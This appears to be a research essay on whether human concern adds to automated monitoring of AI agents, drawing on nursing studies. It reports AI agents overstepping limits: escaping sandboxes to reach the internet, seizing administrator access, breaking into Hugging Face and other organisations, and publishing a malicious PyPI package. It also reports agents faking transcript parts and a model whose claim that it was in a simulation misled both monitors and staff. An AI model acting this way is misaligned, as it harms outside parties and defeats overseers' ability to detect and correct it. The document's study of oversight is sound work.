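- **12 May:** During training, an agent posts the first message for other agents on a shared internal service.
- **Around 26 May:** An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and also sees agents accessing the internet when they aren't allowed to.
- **27 June:** A security tool alerts staff to suspicious activity in the research network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents using the message board. The on-call staff advise that the evaluation doesn't need to stop.
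- **5 July:** The shared service has crashed, and another automated alert brings responders back. They discover that agents have had administrator access, take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials.
- **7 July:** Cybersecurity evaluations resume. The agents find a new way to reach the internet the next day.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI agent system has attacked it.
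- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** An automated alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation.
- **20 July:** Investigators find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realise that they may be investigating the same incident.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the May observation and the June alert. The May observation is the best evidence in this case that people noticed misbehaviour, since it came about a month before the first security alert that OpenAI mentions. But OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told. As late as 6 July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or appreciate why it mattered.

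Similarly, in June the software flagged the right agents about a day after they had gained administrator access. Responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing, but the people on call let them continue. Hospital staff in the MERIT trial likewise often failed to call the emergency team to patients who plainly met the criteria. More sensitive observers wouldn't have helped OpenAI much unless someone had been prepared to act on what they saw.

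Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI understood its own role, and it gives most of the credit to software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models sort real signals from noise in its security data, and that a combination of these signals revealed the attack. The agents' last recorded action was on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that alerts reached people too late over the weekend, though the company doesn't say so directly.

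OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of internal coding agents, not of agents in research evaluations like this one, so it would be wrong to conclude that a monitor had read these agents' reasoning and judged it harmless. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI reached that conclusion in hindsight, and the June alert shows that alerting the security team doesn't always stop the agents.

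The account of who noticed what also comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their remit. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, too much to read in full, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had faked small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, but a person reading those transcripts might have read some false material.

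### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check whether something similar had happened with Claude. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by the next day the company had found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet available.

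The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic and the outside company that built the evaluations hadn't known about the misconfiguration. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't detected the activity when Anthropic reached them, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third. In a later report, Anthropic says the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so they weren't too brief for an attentive person to notice.

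The first search also missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. SecurityWeek reports that this session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A person spending one minute on each of the 481 million transcripts would need about 4,000 working years.

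No one seems to have had a bad feeling about any of these runs. The software did nearly all the reading, but people decided to search after hearing about another company's problem, and later assembled files for an outside investigator, which exposed a gap in the search. This human contribution differed from a nurse's worry, and in these cases it was more useful than watching individual runs could have been.

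Software also caught part of one incident much sooner. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security system removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run it, including a security company's malware scanner, which let Claude obtain some of that company's credentials. The removal limited the damage but didn't alert Anthropic, which learned about the incident only from its July search.

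### Reasoning that misled both software and people

Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it found in July. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. A new set of monitors that read the agent's reasoning after the run would have caught all but the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor classified the harm as not real on that basis.

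Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July. In their first report, they described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had said it believed the targets were simulated. They did think Mythos 5 had gone to excessive lengths to publish the package. But by September they had concluded that its reasoning was biased and its conduct reckless, and they regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

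Experiments helped change their minds. When the researchers showed new copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without the preceding conversation, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence that the environment was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily but usually kept going, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

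A human observer isn't automatically independent of the monitor, because a persuasive explanation from the agent can mislead both if they both rely on it. An observer might do better by looking at the agent's actions before reading its explanation. Mythos 5, for example, was trying to find money for a phone number so that it could open an email account. Anthropic thought that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

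Automated checks have also found problems before anyone outside was harmed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of recent evaluations that found several misconfigured test environments. Models had made use of them, but none of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere.

### Who noticed first

The delays in this table run from when the behaviour started to when someone or something first noticed it. "Not public" marks details missing from the company's account.

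| Case | First to notice | Delay | What automated checks had found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some expert testers; number not public | None; before launch | Nothing wrong | OpenAI launched, then began a rollback four days later |
| Claude's worse answers, 2025 | Users | Short | Nothing clear | Investigation opened weeks later |
| Message board at OpenAI, May 2026 | An internal team | About two weeks | No alert reported | Not public |
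| Agents in OpenAI's network, June 2026 | A security tool | About a day after they gained administrator access | Correct alert | Staff let the evaluation continue |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face's detection software | About two days or less | Correct alert | Hugging Face cut off access |
| OpenAI's role in that break-in | OpenAI's responders | Nine days | An alert about other activity | OpenAI stopped the evaluation |
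| Three Anthropic incidents, from April 2026 | A search of old transcripts | Up to three months | No live monitoring | Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations |
| Fourth Anthropic incident, January 2026 | A later search | About seven months | Missed by the first search | Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts |
| Malicious package on PyPI, 2026 | PyPI's security software | About an hour | Correct detection | Automatic removal |

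People noticed the problem first in three of the nine rows where automated checks had found nothing, and two of those three cases involved chatbots or model quality rather than agents. The May observation is the only case in which people noticed an agent's misbehaviour before any reported alert. Automated monitors weren't checking those runs for misbehaviour, so this case can't show that people noticed something a working monitor had judged harmless.

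An outsider can also notice that something is wrong without recognising it as an AI problem. If an agent sent a false report through a public website's form, the staff who read it might reasonably mark it as spam, but the company whose agent sent the report wouldn't see that label.

### Why these incidents can't give a rate

Suppose employees at one company raise 20 concerns a year about agents that the monitors have passed as harmless, and 5 prove correct. At another company, employees raise 2,000 such concerns a year, and 5 prove correct. The positive predictive value is 25% at the first company and 0.25% at the second. But if both companies publish reports only on the five serious incidents, an outsider sees only that each company had five incidents in which an employee had given an early warning.

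The cases missing from the public record are mostly those in which a concern came to nothing. Companies have little reason to publish a report on a tester who felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. But after a serious incident, investigators look for early signs and are likely to find some. OpenAI acknowledges that it identified some of the early signals in the Hugging Face case in hindsight. Similar signals may have appeared in many evaluations that ended harmlessly.

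Other gaps make concern look less useful than it is. If an uneasy user stops an agent before it does any damage, or a monitor blocks a dangerous command, there may be no incident to report. Published incidents therefore overrepresent cases where the user, the monitor or the people responding to them failed. They also leave out anything that nobody has noticed, and the fourth Anthropic incident nearly went unnoticed.

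Some incident reports give the total number of runs, which shows how often the agents misbehaved but not how often a person or a monitor would have noticed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on 28 July 2026. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. That is about 8% of runs in one unusual test, and the Institute urges caution in interpreting it.

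According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more such incidents across the major AI companies, and wants the companies to record them systematically and investigate the most serious ones. Systematic recording would reduce the bias towards incidents that become news. But a record of incidents would still leave out concerns that proved unfounded, and without those it is impossible to calculate how often a concerned person is right.

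## Does what makes nurses' worry informative hold for people who watch AI agents?

It holds only partly, and much depends on who is watching. Nurses can learn to recognise deterioration because patients get worse in fairly regular ways and nurses soon find out how each patient fared. Someone supervising an AI agent has less reliable signs to go on and may never hear about the mistakes they missed. But a user knows what they wanted from the agent, an outsider affected by it can see what it did to them, and a monitor may have neither kind of information.

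### When does a hunch deserve trust?

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out when to trust a professional's intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgments turned out to be wrong. The two psychologists expected to disagree but ended up agreeing on most points.

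In their account, skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the person's memory, even if the person can't say what it is. For this to work, certain signs in the environment have to go reliably with certain outcomes. The person also needs a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Their best medical example is a group of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found that they were using a range of signs, including some that the medical literature hadn't yet described and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. A trader's feeling about a stock is unlikely to rest on reliable signs, because the price would already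 reflect any that the public information contained.

People can't tell from how a hunch feels whether it is reliable. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that skill is often narrower than it seems. For example, an auditor who is good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

These two conditions help make concern accurate. The ward studies suggest three more that help it add signal to a score. The observer needs information that the score lacks, enough contact with the patient to know what is normal, and a workload that leaves attention to spare.

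Ward nurses meet the five conditions fairly well, but the feedback they get can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected the people he had worried about and seemed to be proved right. A nurse whose call leads to a precautionary transfer gets a milder form of the same false confirmation.

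### Who has information that the monitor lacks?

| Observer | What they see | What they may know that the monitor doesn't | Nearest hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of flagged runs | The same record as the monitor | Little, though they may read it differently | A doctor reading the chart in another building |
| User | Their own request and the result | What they wanted and what they would have refused | A nurse at the bedside |
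| Outsider | The effect on them | That effect, and what is normal in their own systems | A relative |

A reviewer who reads the same log as the monitor is in the position Meehl warned about, using human judgment to combine the same information. Such a reviewer can still help, as did the radiologists who corrected eight algorithms without any extra information. But the reviewer's contribution depends on reading the log better than the monitor does, and a better monitor could remove that advantage. A reviewer may also accept the same misleading explanation from the agent, as Anthropic's staff did at first with Claude Mythos 5.

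Users know what they meant, and that advantage is harder to replace. In an incident Anthropic describes, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer can see that the agent guessed, but only the user knows straight away whether it guessed right.

Users can help the monitor by writing down what they want, but they often don't know in advance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the three people who noticed that ticket prices varied by day, one wanted to use the average price, one the maximum and one the weekend price. Others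 changed their goals once they saw partial results.

Users know much less about how the agent did the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user's unease should therefore be more informative when the agent has done the wrong thing than when it has done the right thing in a dangerous way.

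Outsiders know the least about the task but can see harm that the logs don't record. Someone who runs a website knows what its traffic usually looks like, much as a parent knows how a child usually behaves. But an outsider may see only one odd event, may not know that an agent caused it, and has no equivalent of the red hospital poster with a number to call.

### Knowing what normal looks like

Users of AI agents have plenty of contact time with them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it. But they mostly see results. Each prompt sets off around 10 actions and 2,400 words of output on average. The typical stretch of work between prompts lasts only about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's earlier data, while the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

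*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes people who look more closely, a team in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do ordinary lab work. The researchers did fieldwork there for the research institute Data & Society. One task was to use videos to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average those figures. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed the automated check. The team found the problem only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

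In this small but clear case, people caught a shortcut that an automated check had passed. They knew the lab's usual method and checked whether the agent had used it, rather than following a hunch. A monitor instructed to check the same thing might well have caught the shortcut too.

Another task in the same lab shows that knowing what is normal helps people catch some errors but not others. An agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Before trusting the labels, the lead researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines didn't move in opposite directions, something had gone wrong. A nurse who notices that a talkative patient has gone quiet is making a similar check. But looking at the plot wouldn't reveal one common mistake. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one,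 so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

In both tasks, the useful knowledge was about flies and laboratory methods, not about AI agents. Subject expertise was also associated with better outcomes in Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble. Anthropic found firm evidence of eventual success in 15% of these sessions when the user seemed to be an expert in the subject, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for other users. These figures are partly circular because Claude judged users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user.

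More knowledgeable users also give themselves more to check. An expert's prompt set off 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's.

An agent's work can also look right when it is wrong. A patient's appearance and health share an underlying cause, so appearance is a useful sign even though it sometimes misleads. But a language model can produce tidy code and a sensible-sounding explanation whether or not its answer is right. In the second of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

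### How often do people notice an agent's mistakes?

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on this question. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that an automated check caught in two, and had a silent fault that the check missed in the other two. They warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

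The silent faults are close to the situation that matters most for added signal, where the software has missed a problem and a person might still notice it. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average reflects the researchers' choice of faults as much as people's ability.

Most of the failures happened despite some effort to check the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but in 23 cases they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Participants produced evidence that could expose the fault in 35 cases, recognised it in 30 of those, and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more faults by less direct routes. In one task, the agent's code for a running bill ignored refunds. To expose the fault, a participant had to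 try a charge followed by an equal refund and see that the balance wasn't zero.

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault. They were less sure in the other nine, which may be the closest the experiment came to concern without a reason. Such doubt would be useful if people were rarely unsure about correct code, but these figures don't show how often they were.

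Skill in Python helped people fix the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that people develop a feel for agents just by using them.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested people on web research instead of code. In their first study, the agent and its supervisor together got the aquarium question wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six of these, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and half of those participants noticed. The next two studies, also with 12 people each, asked participants whether a finished answer was correct. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

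| What participants saw | Wrong answers they caught | Correct answers they failed to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 1 of 12 |
| Short explanation with linked screenshots | 12 of 23 | 2 of 12 |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 0 of 12 |
| Final study: the agent's ordinary record | 13 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Final study: improved display | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

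(In the first three rows, participants could also answer that they had too little information, and the researchers counted this as correct for some tasks.)

The first three displays were tested with different questions, so their ranking is uncertain. The final study was better balanced and tested a display that combined the best features of the earlier ones. Participants caught the same number of wrong answers as before, but their average confidence in their judgments of the ones they missed rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

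People's judgment in these studies was still informative. With the ordinary record, they rejected 54% of the wrong answers and 8% of the correct ones, a likelihood ratio of about 6.5. This ratio is very uncertain because it depends on two false alarms. It is higher than the ratio for carers' worry in Melbourne and lower than that for high worry among the Mayo nurses.

But the participants had conditions that few real users have. They were asked directly whether each answer was right, half of the answers were wrong, and they spent nearly four minutes on each. At that pace, checking 10,000 answers would take about 650 hours. If only 50 of the 10,000 were wrong, a likelihood ratio of 6.5 would mean that about 3% of people's objections were justified, assuming they stayed as alert as they were in the experiment.

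### What happens when mistakes are rare?

People who watch AI agents probably wouldn't stay as alert, because people tend to stop checking a system that is usually right. Researchers call this automation complacency. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Passi and Singh argue that this can make a very reliable agent harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

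The *Looks Fine to Me* experiment hints at how fast this can happen. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task in which the automated check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues rightly treat it as suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent faults after a visible failure than before one (40% and 39%).

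Anthropic's permission experiment gives stronger evidence of a decline, because testers rejected a much smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Ordinary use may encourage the same habit of approving commands, since Anthropic says that users accept 93% of permission prompts and are usually right to.

It is less clear whether users keep watching after they stop approving each action. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, which may mean that they are watching. But among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better work needs fewer corrections, so the fall doesn't prove that anyone stopped paying attention, but it does mean that staff had less practice at catching mistakes.

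American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that 34% of 230 American bank professionals surveyed chose reviewers' deference to software as the greatest human risk to their AI safety measures, more than chose any other answer. The survey measured bankers' concerns but did not count the errors their reviewers miss.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because deterioration is rare on wards as well. Nurses at the Mayo Clinic rated most patients 0 or 1 and still picked out many of those who needed a doctor. One likely reason is that nurses notice changes while caring for patients, as they give them medicine, help them to the bathroom and talk to them. Someone whose whole job is to approve an agent's commands has no other task to keep their attention on the work. A programmer who builds on the agent's code is better placed to notice a fault, because it may get in the way of what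 they do next.

Reading more of the record isn't a practical remedy. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to name two cities in answer to a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. With records this long, people look for a quicker test. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. This removes much of the value of a second opinion, because a person who relies on the automated result can't warn anyone when it is wrong. Danish nurses who had learned to focus on high NEWS scores faced a similar risk.

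### Do agents go wrong in regular ways?

The signs of internal bleeding will be the same next year, but an AI company may replace the model behind an agent several times by then, and the new model may make different mistakes. A user who has learned that a certain kind of apology usually means trouble may find that the next version doesn't apologise, or that it apologises even when nothing is wrong.

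Some warning signs should stay useful even when the model changes. Agents have repeatedly exceeded their authority by using credentials they happened to find or by working around a block, and people can learn to watch for such actions. But once people can describe a sign, a developer can add it to the monitor. The signs that remain useful only to people will tend to be those that nobody has managed to describe or that depend on what a particular user wants.

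An agent can also fake parts of its transcript, as some did in the Hugging Face case. Patients sometimes play down their symptoms because they want to go home, but their blood pressure doesn't change to match what the nurse expects. An agent may act differently depending on whether it thinks the situation is real, as Mythos 5 sometimes did in Anthropic's reruns. Anyone who learns what is normal from test runs could therefore misjudge what is normal in real use.

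Human concern can still be useful against deliberate deception, as employees' reports of phishing emails show. Phishers pose as a colleague or a bank to get passwords, and they change their methods when filters catch up. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) ran a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. They sent the employees simulated phishing emails and gave them a button for reporting suspicious messages. The reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly with an acceptable amount of extra work, and employees kept reporting throughout the experiment.

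This worked even though many employees fell for the emails. A phishing campaign reaches many people, and the company needs only a few of them to notice. Concern about AI agents could work the same way when a fault affects many users at once, as with the bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. It would work less well when an agent oversteps in one person's project, because there may be only one witness. The phishing case also depends on recipients having information that the filter lacks, such as whether they were expecting an invoice. It therefore supports listening to users and outsiders more than adding reviewers.

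### Does anyone tell the observer who was right?

Feedback may be the condition that current oversight meets least well. A nurse who is worried about a patient at the start of a shift often knows by the end whether the patient got worse. A user who accepts faulty code may discover the fault months later, or somebody else may fix it without telling them.

People who do raise a concern may also learn little. If a user stops an agent because a command looks dangerous, nobody finds out what the command would have done. The user will probably remember this as a good catch. Like the typhoid doctor, they become more confident without learning whether their judgment was right.

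Reviewers could in principle do better than users here, because a company can investigate a flagged run thoroughly and tell the reviewer what it found. But if the company investigates only flagged runs, reviewers will learn which of their flags were false alarms but not which of the runs they passed were bad.

### Could practice build the skill?

People who watch AI agents may be able to gain experience faster than nurses do. Nurses need years to see enough deteriorating patients, but a company can replay a recorded incident to a hundred people in an afternoon, stop at the moment when the agent first went wrong, and immediately tell each person whether they noticed, which no hospital ward can do. The company can also mix in recordings of harmless runs, so that people learn not to intervene when an agent is working well.

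Researchers identified the signs that experienced neonatal nurses used to spot infections, confirmed them with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme, which Kahneman and Klein say has spread widely. This is some evidence that people can sometimes teach a skill that experts couldn't at first explain, but Kahneman and Klein don't report how many more infections the trained nurses caught.

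The best evidence involving agents comes from *Looks Fine to Me*. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent faults that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants checked no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted. They also recognised the fault more often when their own checks exposed it, in 19 of 20 cases compared with 11 of 15 in the first round.

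This is a large improvement from one round of feedback, but the experiment had no group that went without feedback, so participants may have improved because they got used to the tasks or became suspicious. One said the results made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". Suspicion helps when a third of the tasks contain a hidden fault, but it might not last through a month of ordinary work. The feedback also didn't make participants' confidence a better guide to whether they had missed something.

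Evidence from phishing training suggests that prompt feedback doesn't always help. Companies often show employees a short lesson immediately after they fall for a simulated phishing email. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, this kind of training didn't make employees more resistant to phishing, and it had side effects that could make them more susceptible.

Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, suggests a similar approach for AI systems, in which a company plants errors in the output, records whether reviewers catch them, and shares the results anonymously with the team. This would address complacency by making bad cases more common, and it would address the lack of feedback because someone would know the right answer. The article gives no results from a company that has tried it. Reviewers might also become good at finding planted errors but remain poor at finding real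 ones, especially after the agent's model changes.

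## How should human concern and automated alarms be combined for AI agents?

A person's concern about an AI agent should be enough to get a run reviewed, even if the monitor has classified it as harmless, but a person's lack of concern should not cancel the monitor's alarm. Under this rule, people can catch problems the monitor misses, and their mistakes can't suppress its alarms. It is less certain whether they would catch much, because that depends on how many runs they see and how much the problems they notice differ from those the monitor detects.

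### Five rules

| Rule | When a run gets a response | Can it catch a run the monitor missed? |
|---|---|---|
| Either can raise the alarm | The monitor flags it or a person is concerned | Yes |
| Concern can raise but never cancel | As above, and a person who feels fine about the run can't dismiss the monitor's flag | Yes |
| Weighted score | The monitor's score and the person's concern together pass a threshold | Yes, if concern has enough weight |
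| Both must agree | The monitor flags it and a person is also concerned | No |
| People review only flagged runs | The monitor flags it and a reviewer confirms the problem | No |

The top two rules differ only when the monitor flags a run and the user thinks it is fine. If the user can dismiss every such flag, the company is relying on the user's concern alone. The Danish I-EWS trial, in which nurses could lower scores as well as raise them, gives some reason not to let users dismiss flags so freely.

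Reviewing only flagged runs helps clear false alarms, and OpenAI's safety and security teams largely work this way. But even good reviewers never see the harmful runs that the monitor didn't flag.

### A worked example

Suppose that agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. People see every run and feel concerned about 30% of the harmful ones and 0.2% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so people are as likely to notice a harmful run that the monitor missed as one that it caught. (All these figures are invented.)

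| Who raised a concern | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and person | 24 | 2 | 92% |
| Monitor only | 56 | 997 | 5% |
| Person only | 6 | 198 | 3% |
| Neither | 14 | 98,703 | 0.01% |

The monitor alone catches 80 harmful runs, with 999 false alarms. If either the monitor or a concerned person can raise the alarm, the company catches 86, with about 1,197 false alarms. Human concern adds 6 catches and about 198 false alarms, or 33 for each extra catch.

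If the monitor and a person must both flag a run, there are only 2 false alarms, but the company catches just 24 of the 80 harmful runs that the monitor found. People reviewing flagged runs would probably catch more, because they have been asked to look. In the best-balanced experiment on web agents, people rejected 54% of wrong answers and 8% of correct ones. At those rates, reviewers would confirm 43 of the 80 harmful runs and wrongly confirm about 80 harmless ones.

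Agreement between the monitor and a person is still a good way to decide which runs to review first. The company can review any run that set off the monitor or worried a person, starting with the 26 that did both.

A weighted score adds nothing when both warnings are yes or no, because any threshold reproduces one of the simpler rules. It helps when the monitor's score is graded. The odds that a random run is harmful are 1 to 999, and concern multiplies those odds by 150 (30% divided by 0.2%). Suppose a run's score is below the alarm threshold but is five times as common among harmful runs as among harmless ones. The score raises the odds to 5 to 999, or about 0.5%, and concern raises them to 750 to 999, or 43%. If the score were instead a fifth as common among harmful runs as among harmless ones, the same concern would bring the risk to only 3%. The weighted score puts the first run at the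 top of the queue.

But a company needs records of many harmful runs to set the weights, and few companies have them. Multiplying the odds also counts the same evidence twice if the person and the monitor reacted to the same thing. And if concern has a low weight, it can fail to prompt a review, as happens in hospitals where worry is one item in a combined score and can't trigger a call by itself. A sensible compromise is to order the queue by the weighted score and let strong concern trigger a review whatever the total.

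### What if people miss the same runs, or see only a few?

The six extra catches depend on two generous assumptions. If the only harmful runs people notice are ones the monitor also flags, concern adds no catches but still produces 198 false alarms. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's employees reported nothing that its monitor had missed, which fits this case. If people are instead concerned about exactly the runs the monitor can't assess, they could catch all 20 of its misses.

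The other assumption is that people see every run. If they watch a random 2%, they see on average 2 of the 100 harmful runs, and the monitor will have missed 0.4 of those. Concern then adds only 0.12 catches, or about one for every 830,000 runs. It also adds only 4 false alarms, so the number of false alarms per added catch is the same as before.

Choosing which runs people watch would help a lot. If the 2% they watch contained half of the monitor's misses, concern would add 3 catches instead of 0.12. Likely candidates are tasks where the user's request was ambiguous or the agent sends messages to outsiders.

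The company could also catch more harmful runs without involving anyone, by lowering the monitor's threshold until it produced the same 198 extra false alarms. The benefit depends on how the monitor's scores are distributed. A common textbook assumption is that the scores of harmful and harmless runs follow bell curves of the same width, with harmful runs scoring higher on average. On that assumption, the lower threshold would raise sensitivity from 80% to about 82%.

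| Change | Extra harmful runs caught | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Add concern, with independent errors | 6 | 198 |
| Add concern, with fully shared misses | 0 | 198 |
| Add concern, with people watching 2% of runs | 0.12 | 4 |
| Lower the monitor's threshold | About 2 | 198 |

To catch 6 more harmful runs, as human concern does, the monitor would have to raise about 840 more false alarms. Human concern is therefore the better option if people notice more than about 10% of the harmful runs that the monitor misses and their own false alarms stay this rare.

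It isn't obvious that adding human concern would catch more than lowering the alarm threshold. In Anthropic's permission experiment, testers rejected 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had let through, while Claude Code users reject about 3% of prompts in general. At those rates, people would add 1 catch and nearly 3,000 false alarms to the example. Lowering the threshold until it added that many false alarms would add about 12 catches. The comparison is harsh on human concern, since rejecting a prompt isn't the same as being concerned about a whole run, but it shows how quickly concern loses its advantage when it is common.

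Lowering the alarm threshold catches harmful runs that scored just below the old one, but it can miss runs whose harm depends on something the monitor can't see. For example, if an ordinary command runs a tool that secretly deletes files, the run can score as low as any harmless run. Only a person who has the missing information, or a monitor that is given it, can catch that run.

### What experiments on combining people and AI have found

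*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two main ways to combine human and AI judgements. One is to assist people by showing them the AI's answer or its criticisms before they decide. The other, hybridisation, collects separate judgements and then merges them or chooses between them. An alarm that either a person or the AI can raise is closer to hybridisation.

Most experiments have tested AI assistance, with discouraging results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation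 made no significant difference.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One experiment cited by Vaccaro and colleagues used the same design for two tasks and found both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

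In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. That person could overrule the AI in either direction, so the study is good evidence against letting users dismiss alarms from a monitor that outperforms them. It provides much less evidence about letting users add alarms.

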